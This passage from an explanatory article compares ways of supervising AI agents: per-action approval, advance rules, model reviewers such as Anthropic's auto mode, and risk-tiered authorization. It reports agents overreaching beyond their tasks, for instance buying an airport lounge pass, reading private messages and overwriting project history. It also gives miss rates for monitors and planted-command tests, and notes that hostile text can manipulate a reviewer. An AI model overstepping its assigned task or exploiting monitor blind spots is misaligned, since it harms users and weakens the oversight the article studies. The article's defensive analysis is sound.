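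*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company should therefore not raise an agent's spending limit just because a manager has approved its last hundred payments.

### Fewer prompts

One way to reduce prompts is to let people set rules in advance. Yan compared this with two alternatives in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

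| Method | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first and passes some actions to the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The rules worked poorly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

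The model reviewer, by contrast, flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three of the 11 legitimate ones. People then approved 46% of the overreaching actions it had flagged, so the review prevented only 54% of the overreach.

These results call for some caution. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that set rules, and the difference between that group and the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked for one.

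Anthropic's auto mode goes further by having a model block risky actions itself. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Harmless actions such as reading a file skip review. A fast filter, tuned to err towards flagging, checks the rest, and a slower model re-examines whatever it flags. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user.

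On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the authority check failed rather than the contradiction check. The reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

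In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so having a person approve every action as well would have raised the total to only 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and an outside test was less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed most of the risky actions in a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because some file edits never reach the reviewer. Anthropic does not say how many seconds the reviewer adds to each action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

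A company can also match the review to the risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes quick checks for familiar, low-risk actions and full checks, possibly with human confirmation, for new or risky ones. For example, fixed rules alone could approve the usual monthly electricity bill, while a person would review the first payment to any new account. The paper warns that an attacker could overload the full checks with many borderline requests.

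The full checks are most useful before actions that are hard to reverse, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues. Its audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents found that only six clearly described where such checkpoints are, and only four clearly described whether the agent's work is independently checked. Some developers may have undisclosed controls.

### Merit, false records and shared errors

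Fixed rules can't determine whether a payment is a good idea. The gate in the example confirms that the company ordered and received the chairs, but not that it needed them. Someone has to judge that when approving the order. If the agent also places orders, the order record shows only what the agent decided earlier, so matching an invoice to it proves very little. A person with a budget then needs to approve the purchase separately.

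The records can also be wrong, for instance if a fraudster has persuaded a clerk to change the supplier's bank account in the company's file. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature proves who certified a fact, not that the fact is true. A better safeguard is to hold the first payment to the new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number recorded before the change. The company should also make sure the agent can't edit the delivery record. Certificates from three systems provide little extra assurance if all three copy their data from the same database.

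A language model can judge context that fixed rules miss, but it may make the same errors as the agent it reviews. This risk is greatest when the agent reviews itself, as Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose in *Think Before You Act*. Their agent consults a set of written rules before each consequential action, then proceeds, corrects itself or asks a person. They report good results from case studies, but concede that the same question can produce different verdicts on different runs and that attackers can manipulate the model with hostile text.

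A separate reviewer that can't see the agent's explanation is harder to mislead into approving a bad action. But hiding the explanation won't help if both models misread an instruction such as "clean up" in the same way. Zhu and Wang argue that using one model both to plan an action and to explain it creates correlated failures, though they did not measure this. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the agent's real overreaching actions but only 11% of the commands that researchers had planted. The difference is consistent with the reviewer sharing some of the agent's blind spots, but it could have other causes, since there were few real cases and the two tests were months apart. A company could check this by testing its reviewer on its own agent's past mistakes as well as planted ones.
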